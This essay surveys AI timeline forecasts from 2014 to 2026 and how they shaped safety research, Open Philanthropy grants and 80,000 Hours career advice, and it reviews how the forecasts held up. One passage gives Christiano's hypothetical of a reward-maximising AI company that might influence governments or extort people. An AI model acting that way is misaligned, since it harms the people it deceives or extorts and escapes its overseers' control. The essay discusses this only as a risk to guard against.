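| Discoveries still needed | Average wait for each | Chance of AI within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
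| 1 | 200 years | 9.5% |
| 2 | 100 years | 1.8% |
| 10 | 20 years | about 1 in 9 million |

Hanson expected AI to advance in many small steps. He said most innovation happens that way, and that even the speed records of locomotives rose fairly smoothly. In every academic field, the few most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. He also noted that people had been just as impressed by the latest demonstrations during several earlier AI booms. With so many steps left, he thought people would see AI coming and could prepare then. He compared preparing now to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or addiction to social media.

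Hanson thought that starting early on building a research field makes sense only if AI will arrive in about the time it takes to build the field. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* disagrees with almost everything he said, but attributes this to different intuitions and does not claim to be a rebuttal.

Some of his other remarks support parts of Taylor's case. He said that Yudkowsky and others had stopped engaging with critics once they had funding and recognition, and that they mostly answered high-status people who made offhand remarks rather than long-standing critics. He also proposed testing enthusiastic experts in general by looking at how often insiders who see "radical potential" and ask others to fund it turn out to be right, though nobody in the interview had that figure.

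Hanson also worried about crying wolf. Enthusiasts had said for 50 years that it was time to colonise space, and people had learned to ignore them. He thought 100 cautious experts could warn the public about AI without losing its trust, but 100,000 fans could not. Robert Long, the other interviewer, replied that most people working on AI safety claimed only a small chance of a very large problem. Hanson answered that the experts could not control what the fans said.

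### A right answer and bad reasons

AI has since advanced much faster than Taylor, Baumann or Hanson expected. Six years after Taylor's essay, someone who had commented on it wrote that they had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact, and that AI's boosters had been right about the direction, "whatever their incentives". Another reader thought the essay had aged badly because the people it described as deluded now looked accurate. The ten-year periods given by Baumann and the executives end in late 2028 and 2029, respectively.

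This does not show that the boosters had reasoned well, because someone who always says that AI is near will be right once it is. Suppose that AI had a 30% chance of arriving early. People who predicted this regardless of the evidence would be right 30% of the time, while well-informed people who predicted it might be right 60% of the time. If a forecaster was equally likely to be either kind, a correct prediction would raise the chance that they were well informed from 50% to 67%. But everyone who gave the same early date will be right or wrong together, so we can't use the result to tell the careful forecasters from the ones who wanted funding.

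Forecasters' reasons are a better test than their dates. In 2019 a reader named Matthew replied to Baumann that AGI had at least a 40% chance of arriving by 2040, because progress came mainly from more computing power and not from special insights. He expected that within a decade programs would do high-school mathematics and write news stories indistinguishable from a journalist's. They did both within a few years. But seven months after his first comment, Matthew lengthened his estimate, partly because he had been reading Hanson. He wrote that AI was probably at least 30 years away, and he now thought that everyone would be able to see it coming if it were close.

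## How timeline beliefs shaped research, grants and career advice

A funder can use the threshold rule to decide whether safety work is worth paying for, but not to choose between training researchers, recruiting supporters and working directly on a technical problem. In 2014 and 2015, Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI worked out how that choice should depend on AI timelines. MIRI, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours had to make the same choice in practice. They usually had several reasons for what they did, and the belief that AI might come soon was rarely the main one.

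### Why Ord wanted most direct research to wait

The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help against it. Ord called this nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later learn that another risk was more urgent, that policy work would have achieved more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same work done later.

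Other work is worth more if it comes early. A movement heading in the wrong direction loses less by changing course now than in ten years. A student who gets a degree at 22 can use it for longer than one who gets it at 50. Recruits bring in more recruits, so an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord guessed that such work might be ten times as valuable in 2014 as it would be later.

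Ord was least sure about what he called serial depth. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth, however many builders there are. If safety research also has many steps that must be done in order, hiring thousands of people at the last minute won't help. But the business examples Ord knew of suggested that the work would need a head start of only a couple of years.

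He therefore recommended that people spend the next decade mostly on setting direction, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks for later decades. Some early research would still be useful, for example to find out whether a risk was real or to give the subject academic credibility. Career advice would also change over time, first favouring movement building, then gathering flexible resources such as money or influence, and finally specialist technical work.

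This plan assumed plenty of time. Ord took the median dates from Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2040 for all respondents and 2050 for the most-cited researchers, and inferred that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. But in the same survey, the combined date for a 10% chance of AI was 2022. If AI had arrived then, people following Ord's plan would still have been recruiting and would not have done most of the direct research.

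### Why Cotton-Barratt gave early arrival extra weight

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) examined how the timing of AI affects the value of work on its risks. If AI comes late, many people will have had time to work on those risks, including some who are still children. If it comes soon, only people already able to help can contribute, so each does a larger share of the total work. Each person's work also matters more, because extra work on a problem usually achieves less as the total grows.

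Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of the work done on it. This assumption is reasonable when nobody knows how hard a problem is to within even a factor of a hundred. Each doubling of the work then adds about the same chance of success, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. If *x* is the total work done before AI arrives, one extra researcher-year raises the chance of success by an amount proportional to 1/*x*.

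Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI arrives early, after 1,000 researcher-years of safety work, and a 90% chance that it arrives late, after 10,000. The value of an extra researcher-year is then proportional to these figures:

| Scenario | Probability | Total work before arrival | Value of an extra researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 1,000 | 0.10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00010 |
| Late | 90% | 10,000 | 0.90 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00009 |

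The early scenario is one-ninth as likely as the late one, but work aimed at it is worth slightly more. Work on either scenario is worth the same when the chance of early arrival is about 9%. If that chance is 1%, work aimed at the late scenario is worth about ten times as much. A researcher who accepted Karnofsky's 10% estimate could therefore reasonably concentrate on early arrival, but one who accepted only his more cautious 1% should not.

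The result also depends on people knowing little about how hard the problem is. If researchers knew that it would take at least 5,000 researcher-years, an extra year would achieve nothing in the early scenario, because they would fail anyway. Cotton-Barratt advised people with a better idea of the difficulty to use that instead of the logarithm.

#### His own estimates

Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, and asked colleagues at FHI for the numbers. Their median answers were that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the late scenario would receive ten times as much work in total. The value of work on early arrival, relative to late arrival, was therefore

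0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

This calculation assumes that work today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work and the total keeps growing exponentially. A project that raises the total by 1% today then keeps it 1% higher for good. The larger total in the late scenario no longer reduces the value of working on it, and only the amount of work already done matters. His colleagues' median guess was that the late scenario had received three times as much as the early one, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival.

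Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two results. Researchers should therefore give more attention to early arrival, and people recruiting researchers should give more to late arrival, which makes his advice more compatible with Ord's than it first appears. But the estimates varied enormously. Multiplying everyone's lowest answers for the direct-work calculation gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. He admitted that using a different person's estimates could reverse the conclusion, and said only that the models "weakly suggest" more attention to early arrival.

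The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* describes a later project in which he planned to improve the estimates, partly by checking how well people had predicted what would help against earlier threats.

Cotton-Barratt also suggested why people might neglect early arrival. If it has a 1% chance, someone who spends 20 years preparing for it will seem to have wasted those years 99 times out of 100. Few people want to take that risk, even if the work was worthwhile.

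### MIRI's foundational research

MIRI's main research programme, *agent foundations*, studied mathematical questions about ideal reasoning, such as how to assign a probability to a theorem that nobody has proved, or how a machine could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The programme seemed to assume that there was plenty of time before advanced AI arrived. But Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, described its strategy as doing research that others would not do, a reason that doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives. The need for a long series of basic discoveries would be another reason to start early.

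In 2016 MIRI added a second programme, on how to make systems like present-day machine learning systems behave as people intend. Its talk that year, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, starts from the possibility that AGI will have much in common with such systems.

The following April, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that the research staff, on average, gave a "moderately higher probability" to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. They still disagreed with one another, and their combined estimate was a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035.

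Most of the listed reasons concerned the effort going into AI research rather than technical results. The field was attracting more money and talent, companies working in it showed clearer signs of profit, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI group openly aimed at AGI. The technical evidence was AlphaGo, which showed MIRI's staff that existing techniques ran into surprisingly few obstacles when scaled up, though they did not consider it a great conceptual advance. They now expected AI to need fewer breakthroughs to match people in other areas.

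Soares concluded that good relations with the leading AI laboratories would matter more to MIRI's strategy, because fewer new ones would have time to appear before AGI. He also concluded that MIRI should favour research that would produce results sooner and that suited AI systems like those of the time.

But MIRI had already been moving in both directions, and said so. Its machine learning programme was a year old. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had persuaded the staff to spend less time on general outreach and more on working with researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind. The new timelines made MIRI move faster and with more confidence, and Soares handed over much of his management work to do more research.

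At the end of 2017, MIRI (2017) told donors it hoped to hire about ten more research staff within two years, mostly software engineers. It expected its budget to rise from about $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019. Timelines were only one reason for this expansion. MIRI had said in 2015 that it might explore several programmes at once when it could support a larger team, and by late 2017 it had much more money.

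MIRI also kept working on agent foundations, although Soares expected its ideas to come too late if deep learning was already close to AGI. Someone who planned only for AGI arriving early would have stopped this research.

### Christiano's case for working with known methods

In November 2016 Paul Christiano argued that safety researchers should concentrate on "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI built from known methods without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought developers would most likely train it by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. He gave the example of an automated company that learns to maximise its profit, which might make cheaper widgets but might also influence governments or extort people. Nobody knew how to train such a system to do what people want instead of what is easy to measure.

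Christiano answered Ord's worry about nearsightedness by arguing that researchers would learn little from waiting. They could already write programs that might become very capable with enough computing power, and they would not learn how to control such a system just by having the finished version. If the right safety method depended on some unknown detail, he argued, knowing that detail would speed up the work by at most 1 divided by the probability of the most likely possibility. For instance, if the most likely design had a 25% chance, betting on it would slow researchers by at most a factor of four. Ord had suggested that early research might be less effective by a factor of ten or more.

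Timelines were part of Christiano's case. He put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%, and thought that if it was possible, there was a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years. Like Cotton-Barratt, he expected diminishing returns to safety work. He guessed that an hour of it was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as it was if AI arrived later. If the chance of AI within 15 years were 10%, the early and late scenarios would have weights of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which are nearly equal, as in the example with researcher-years.

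The chance that AGI would arrive early strengthened Christiano's case, but he could have recommended much the same research even if AGI were 50 years away, because his other arguments would still hold. He expected later systems to share many techniques with prosaic AGI, and thought researchers would make more progress with a concrete design to work with. Some people at MIRI believed that nobody could make prosaic AGI safe without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that if they were right, people urgently needed strong evidence of it, because developers would then have to agree not to build such systems.

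### Open Philanthropy's priority and its grant to OpenAI

Karnofsky said the chance of advanced AI arriving early affected how highly Open Philanthropy ranked AI risk, but not whether it worked on the subject. In 2015, while he was still changing his mind about timing, Open Philanthropy helped fund FLI's research grants and paid the researcher Daniel Dewey to map the field. Open Philanthropy's account of how his views changed lists these steps, along with the new timelines, as things that made the cause more appealing.

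Much of what Karnofsky planned for 2016 made sense for almost any AI timeline. He wanted to fund fellowships, academic centres and workshops, and he preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios to work that relied on precise predictions. He had also come to believe that some technical problems were worth studying "regardless of how long" transformative AI took. The 10% estimate mainly led senior staff to spend more time on AI that year.

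The estimate mattered more in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory little more than a year old. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership instead. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, oversee its safety and governance work with one other member, and visit about once a week. The staff wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" this partnership more than on what OpenAI would do with the money.

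The amount was far larger than Open Philanthropy's other grants for AI risk. FHI received just under $2 million the same month (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support*, 2017), and MIRI received $3.75 million over three years that October (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017).

Open Philanthropy gave timelines as one reason for the difference. Its staff thought AI risk would be disproportionately important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. MIRI reasoned similarly about the leading laboratories. But the staff also said that they could not make good plans more than ten years ahead, and that a close relationship with OpenAI would help them respond to whatever happened, which supports the grant even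 if AI comes late. The board seat was the main reason for the grant, and the possibility of early arrival helped to justify the amount.

The evidence for early arrival was not independent of the evidence for OpenAI's importance. Dario Amodei, one of the advisers behind the 10% estimate, worked at OpenAI. So did Christiano, who also advised Open Philanthropy. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this and said it had relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted its criteria.

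Critics objected that the grant might help OpenAI build AGI sooner. One pointed out that OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses, so a yearly instalment of $10 million was worth nearly a third of its spending. Losing a year matters more to safety researchers who have ten years left than to those who have fifty, so short timelines increased the grant's possible harm as well as its possible benefit.

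### 80,000 Hours and the choice between training and starting now

80,000 Hours has ranked AI risk as the most pressing problem since 2016. In a 2017 profile for the group, Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide worked directly on making AI safe, and that spending on the problem would total only $9 million that year.

In response to the objection that it was too early to start working on AI risk, Wiblin wrote that people should begin "just in case", because surveys suggested perhaps a 10% chance of human-level AI arriving in 10 to 20 years. He also recommended starting even if AI was at least 50 years away, because the solution might need a series of insights, each building on the last, and early work could create the organisations that later researchers would need. Short timelines were one of several arguments he made for a career in AI risk.

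Starting on the problem did not have to mean skipping an education. Wiblin suggested technical research to people capable of completing a PhD at one of the top 20 programmes in computer science or a similar subject, though he did not consider the degree essential. Whether such training is worthwhile depends on how long the student can use it. Suppose a PhD takes five years, and the student contributes nothing to AI safety during that time:

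| Years until AI arrives | Working years without a PhD | Working years with one | Extra yearly output needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 167% |
| 15 | 15 | 10 | 50% |
| 40 | 40 | 35 | 14% |

Even if AI arrives in the middle of Wiblin's 10-to-20-year range, a PhD is worthwhile if it makes someone 50% more productive. That seems plausible for technical research, and some jobs may require a PhD. The argument for starting work immediately is much stronger if AI is less than ten years away.

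People also disagreed about what to learn. 80,000 Hours had told readers that effective altruism was short of particular skills, such as the ability to do great AI safety research. In *The career and the community* (2019), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that people often become influential because of their broader *career capital*, which includes contacts and reputation as well as skills. By Ord's reasoning, broad career capital is the better choice if AI is far away, because people can use it for whatever turns out to matter. Specialist skills suit someone who expects to need them soon. 80,000 Hours listed not updating its career capital articles among its mistakes of 2018, so readers making this choice were relying on advice the staff knew was out of date.

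Timelines could also change the value of careers outside AI. Grace told Wiblin and Harris that she would see less point in improving the education of gifted children, because AI that was better than people at many things would probably make any progress obsolete. She was thinking of changes over the next century or two, so her argument did not require AI to arrive very early.

The clearest case of a timeline driving a decision came later, when 80,000 Hours narrowed its work to focus on AGI. The first reason it gave was that AGI by 2030 was plausible. The right choice for one person could still be different from the organisation's. Alex Lawsen, who managed 80,000 Hours' career advisers, explained in an interview for the organisation why shorter timelines don't necessarily mean that someone should try to work on AI right away.

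### Whether effort achieves most if AI comes soon

Some people go further than Cotton-Barratt and argue that anyone worried about AI should concentrate on the earliest scenarios, because these are more neglected and more dangerous. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, and Mia Taylor questioned this argument in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They considered three dates by which AI might do all the work of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They asked how much people could achieve if each date turned out to be right, and called this leverage.

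They agreed that fewer people will have worked on the problem if AI comes early. But a longer wait also gives the community time to grow. It had been growing by 10 to 25% a year, which would give it two to six times as many resources after eight years. If returns are logarithmic and a donor's money grows as fast as everyone else's work, the donor can achieve as much in 2035 as in 2027, because the donor's share of the total stays the same. For the same reason, growth cancelled the advantage of early arrival in Cotton-Barratt's second calculation.

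MacAskill and Taylor also thought people had overlooked the value of what they were saving. Preventing AI from taking over is worth more if the future then goes well in other ways. They estimated this by multiplying four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes almost all power, that no other catastrophe ruins the future, that enough influential people have good values, and that society manages to reflect and bargain well. On a scale where 1 is certainty of a nearly ideal future, they got these results:

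| | AI by 2027 | AI by 2035 | AI by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both gave the highest value to the 2035 scenario. They thought a sudden advance in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power. They also thought China would be more likely to lead in AI by 2045, and they expected the future to be worse if authoritarian governments controlled more of it. By their estimates, reducing the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario was worth as much as reducing it by about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 scenario.

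MacAskill and Taylor advised experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately to focus on the possibility that AI arrives early, because they might well be able to contribute in time. They advised funders to plan for AI arriving closer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before the end of 2027. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, they tentatively recommended planning for arrival in 2045, because they thought AI would then be less likely to take over and make that work useless.

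The numbers are too rough to rely on heavily. MacAskill's are about a third to a fifth of Taylor's, and Taylor's inputs for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. The two admitted that they might have ranked 2027 first if they had made their estimates on another day. They considered the calculation less important than the idea behind it, that people should ask how valuable their success would be as well as how likely it is.

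Which scenario to focus on depends on probability as well as leverage. Suppose someone gives the 2027 scenario a 10% chance and the 2035 scenario a 40% chance. By Taylor's figures, they should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk more than five times as much in that scenario as in the 2035 one. Cotton-Barratt's argument can justify a factor that large for a researcher with rare skills, but probably not for a donor who can wait.

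The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* modelled when funders should spend their money and concluded that they should probably spend more now. It cited a rough estimate that effective altruism's funds had grown by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, to about $46 billion. But donors who wait also risk losing money before they can spend it. The FTX Foundation, one of the funders the paper named, collapsed in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt.

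Some choices are less stark, because researchers who prepare for early arrival also build a community that can keep working if AI comes late. Forethought gives examples of work that suits only one case, such as outreach to high-school students, which has little value if AI arrives in 2027. But some work that would help with a late arrival can't be postponed. For example, a politician who might hold high office in 2045 may need support in a state legislature race now.

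## How the estimates look after GPT-3 and later systems

Most of the dates forecast between 2014 and 2019 have not yet passed. The main surveys put the 50% date for HLMI in 2040 or later, and Open Philanthropy's 20-year window runs until 2036. Only some of the 10% dates have passed, all without HLMI arriving: 2022 for Müller and Bostrom's whole sample, 2024 for their most-cited researchers, and 2025 for Grace and colleagues' averaged curves.

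### What a missed 10% date shows

A forecaster who gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022 also gave it a 90% chance of not arriving, so its absence barely counts against the forecast. Suppose a second forecaster had given it only a 1% chance of arriving, and so a 99% chance of not arriving. A reader who had trusted both equally should now trust the second slightly more, by 52% to 48%.

A long series of such forecasts would be more informative. If someone gave each of 40 unrelated inventions a 10% chance of arriving, about four should arrive, and the chance of none arriving would be only 1.5%. But the community's forecasts were nearly all about one event, so they will succeed or fail together.

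More than half of the period Open Philanthropy's forecast covers has passed. If transformative AI had the same chance of arriving every year, and forecasters had learned only that it had not come yet, the original 10% estimate would now imply about a 5% chance of it arriving by 2036. But forecasters have also learned a great deal by watching what AI can do.

### Open Philanthropy's definition in December 2026

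By December 2026 AI had probably not met any of the three criteria in Karnofsky's detailed definition, but it was much closer than in 2016, especially in science.

To qualify through science, AI must be able to do *all* the work of the scientists behind a technology as important as the steam engine or farming. The best evidence comes from research on AI itself. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks the model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

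METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI could not yet do all of a scientist's job, since a large part of it is deciding what is worth testing.

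AI's share of AI research and development is growing fast at some laboratories. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of this work at the company in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to a summary in the blogger Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment, much as Open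 Philanthropy's readers had to trust Karnofsky's account of private conversations.

To qualify through paid work, AI must be able to do most of the full-time jobs that existed in 2016, or jobs that earn more than half of all wages, at roughly human cost, whether or not employers have adopted it. Much of the world's work is physical, such as farming, building, cooking and nursing, and robots can't do most of it. AI is closer to the wage threshold than to the one for number of jobs, because office work tends to pay better. But METR's results suggest that AI still lacks some of the judgment that many well-paid jobs require.

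AI could also qualify by causing a transition directly, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons. In AXRP's podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Open Philanthropy's Ajeya Cotra said that for a transition to be large enough, economic growth would have to become ten times faster, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Growth has not sped up by anything close to that much.

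### The milestones of the 2016 survey

Some forecasts have come due. Besides HLMI, Grace and colleagues had asked machine learning researchers about 32 narrower tasks. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), compared their median dates with what AI could do by the middle of that year. These are some of his results, with the researchers' answers from a 2022 repeat of the survey and one later achievement added:

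| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not by mid-2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by mid-2023 |
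| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | Not by mid-2023 |

Alexander counted six tasks that the researchers had expected too early and six they had expected too late, and judged their overall accuracy "just right". In his table, though, they expected tasks too early more often than too late. AI did six tasks before the median date, two on time and three up to a year late, and six were due but not done. When he compared the two surveys, he listed two of the six early successes, transcribing speech and building a 3D scene from a video, as not yet done. Even so, most of the errors were only a few years.

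#### Different wording, different scores

The essay forecast looks exactly right partly because of the version Alexander chose, which seems to use only the answers in years. Grace and colleagues combined the year and probability versions of the question and published a date of 2026 for the same task. In another example Alexander gives, researchers asked when AI would have a 50% chance of classifying images said 2020, but those asked for the chance by 2026 also said 50%. If AI had managed the task in 2023, the first group would have been too optimistic and the second too pessimistic.

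Fifteen of the 32 median dates in his table are 2026, exactly ten years after the survey. Many respondents probably said "ten years" about anything that seemed hard but possible, since it is unlikely that so many different tasks were all really ten years away.

#### The 2022 repeat

Forecasts were much worse in 2022, when researchers answered the same question about the same tasks. About 740 took part, 45 of whom had also answered in 2016. The median forecast for poker was 2027, but a program called Pluribus had already mastered the game in 2019. OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, three months after the survey closed, and judges ruled that it met five more of the milestones. The researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

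Alexander suspected that respondents tended to give a number of years from the present rather than a particular date. If people always say that a medium-hard task is six years away, and it happens in 2023, those asked in 2016 will look very accurate and those asked in 2022 will not. The figures partly fit this explanation, since the typical predicted date moved three years later over the six years between the surveys. It would have moved six years later if respondents had always given the same number of years, and not at all if they had a fixed date in mind and no new information.

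The researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would manage the tasks. The correlation between their predicted order and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. In 2022, they expected AI to manage *Angry Birds* first.

#### Mathematics since 2023

The biggest error became clear after Alexander's review. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, while the best student had scored 90. The median estimate in the 2016 survey was that AI would match the best students in 2051, although respondents in 2022 had brought that forward to 2027.

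The 2016 respondents were about right on writing and coding, decades too late on competition mathematics, and too early on laundry and some games. AI can now read aloud and compose songs well enough to fool many listeners, so it has probably met a few more of the milestones predicted for 2026. Robots have folded clothes in demonstrations, but that is much easier than matching the best human.

A single forecast for every task hides such differences. These differences delay HLMI, which requires every skill, more than transformative AI, because a system can count as transformative for its work in science alone.

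### GPT-3 and the forecasts it changed

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a neural network trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. It was more than a hundred times as large as its predecessor, GPT-2. Without special training for each task, it could translate, answer questions and write passable prose. For people who had wondered whether general methods and more computing power would be enough, GPT-3 was better evidence than AlphaGo, because one network could do many different things.

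Users of Metaculus, a website where people make and score forecasts, estimate when an AI will pass a college entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game and hold a convincing conversation. Alexander reports that the community's estimate fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, then rose by about 15 years for no clear reason. It fell again in April 2022, when Google described a larger language model, PaLM. It hardly changed after ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4, which surprised the public much more.

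PaLM mostly confirmed what researchers already knew, that language models improve predictably with more computing power. Forecasters who had believed this had little reason to change their dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a likely explanation for the timing of such changes. A striking result makes people go back to the question and think harder, and they may then change their minds because of arguments that were available all along.

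### Cotra's model

Cotra tried to replace this kind of guessing with a calculation. She did most of the work on her report between about May 2019 and July 2020, a month after GPT-3 came out, and published it that September. It extended the earlier estimates from brain-sized hardware, but used the cost of *training* an AI instead of the cost of running one:

1. Estimate how many calculations it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Cotra took a weighted average of several biological comparisons, or "anchors", most of them based on the brain's computing power.
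2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce that number.
3. Estimate how quickly computing gets cheaper.
4. Estimate how much a developer would be willing to spend.

In Cotra's model, transformative AI becomes likely once a developer can afford the training. Steps 2 to 4 together give the growth in *effective compute*, the computing power available after allowing for better algorithms. Her median date was about 2052, and she gave a 15% chance by 2036.

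#### The parameter that went wrong

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, finds that most of the model held up well. AI improved mainly through more computing power, companies built giant data centres, and Cotra's estimates of spending and prices were close. But she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

If *R* is the amount of computing power needed, *E* the amount available now and *g* the yearly growth factor, the wait is

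*T* = log(*R*/*E*) ÷ log *g*

If the gap is a factor of 10¹², roughly the distance the review describes, it takes about 22 years to close at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later than this simple calculation gives, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly once it became very large. A reviewer who put the measured growth rates into a later version of her model got a date of 2030.

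Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithms improved by about 30% a year, while the measured figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, in which the computing power needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She then chose a slower rate because she thought researchers could improve a narrow, well-defined task more easily than a general one. General tasks turned out to be easier to improve, because image recognition at the level of 2012 had become an easy problem with little left to gain, while there was far more room for improvement at the frontier. Cotra had warned readers that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had studied least.

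Yudkowsky had objected that someone would discover a new approach long before 2050 and make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody had done so by 2026. He was right to expect AI sooner than the model predicted, but the reason was faster progress with deep learning.

#### The 2022 update

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probabilities of transformative AI to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, and moved her median to 2040. She had chosen 2036 to check a 2016 claim by her colleague Karnofsky, who had estimated a probability of at least 10% by that year.

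A change from 15% to 35% multiplies the odds by

(0.35 ÷ 0.65) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 3

In the update, she explained that what she had seen and thought about since 2020 was three times as likely if transformative AI would arrive by 2036 as if it would not. Only part of this shift came from new results. The biggest reason was that she now thought AI could be transformative with fewer abilities. She had pictured AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science, but now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because faster AI research would soon produce the rest. She had also underestimated by a factor of almost ten how much computing a dollar could buy in 2020.

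Cotra named pressures that could bias her update in either direction. People might think less of her earlier work if she changed her mind too much, which pushed her towards a small update. She was pushed towards shorter timelines because most of her friends expected AI soon, and she constantly heard that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short. She had also spent far more time picturing worlds in which AI moved fast. Taylor had complained about this kind of social pressure in 2019, but Cotra disclosed it, so readers could allow for it.

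One reader pointed out that Cotra's probabilities rose quickly until 2040 and then by only about one percentage point a year. Cotra replied that a boom in spending can't last forever. If it failed to produce transformative AI by then, spending and computing power would grow more slowly, and so would the chance of success.

### The surveys after ChatGPT

AI researchers as a group changed their minds later than Cotra did. Between 2016 and 2022 their median date for HLMI moved by only about a year, to 2060, although GPT-3 had appeared in between. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, with 2,778 researchers from six leading publication venues, the median fell to 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey fourteen months before. The date for automating every occupation fell by almost five decades, to 2116, but it was still much later than the HLMI date, which covers every task rather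 than every occupation.

The researchers now expected AI to be able to do their jobs 25 years sooner than the 2022 respondents had. They expected it to write a bestselling novel by about 2030, while the 2016 respondents had said 2046.

By 2026 the forecasts of different groups had moved further apart:

| Forecast made | By whom | What they were predicting | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Machine learning researchers | HLMI | 2061 |
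| 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI | about 2052 |
| Summer 2022 | Machine learning researchers | HLMI | 2060 |
| 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| October 2023 | AI researchers | HLMI | 2047 |
| February 2026 | AI safety leaders | AGI, including most physical jobs | 2033 |
| April and May 2026 | Panel of AI experts | AGI, non-physical work only | 2050 |
| April and May 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2047 |

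#### Safety leaders and outside experts

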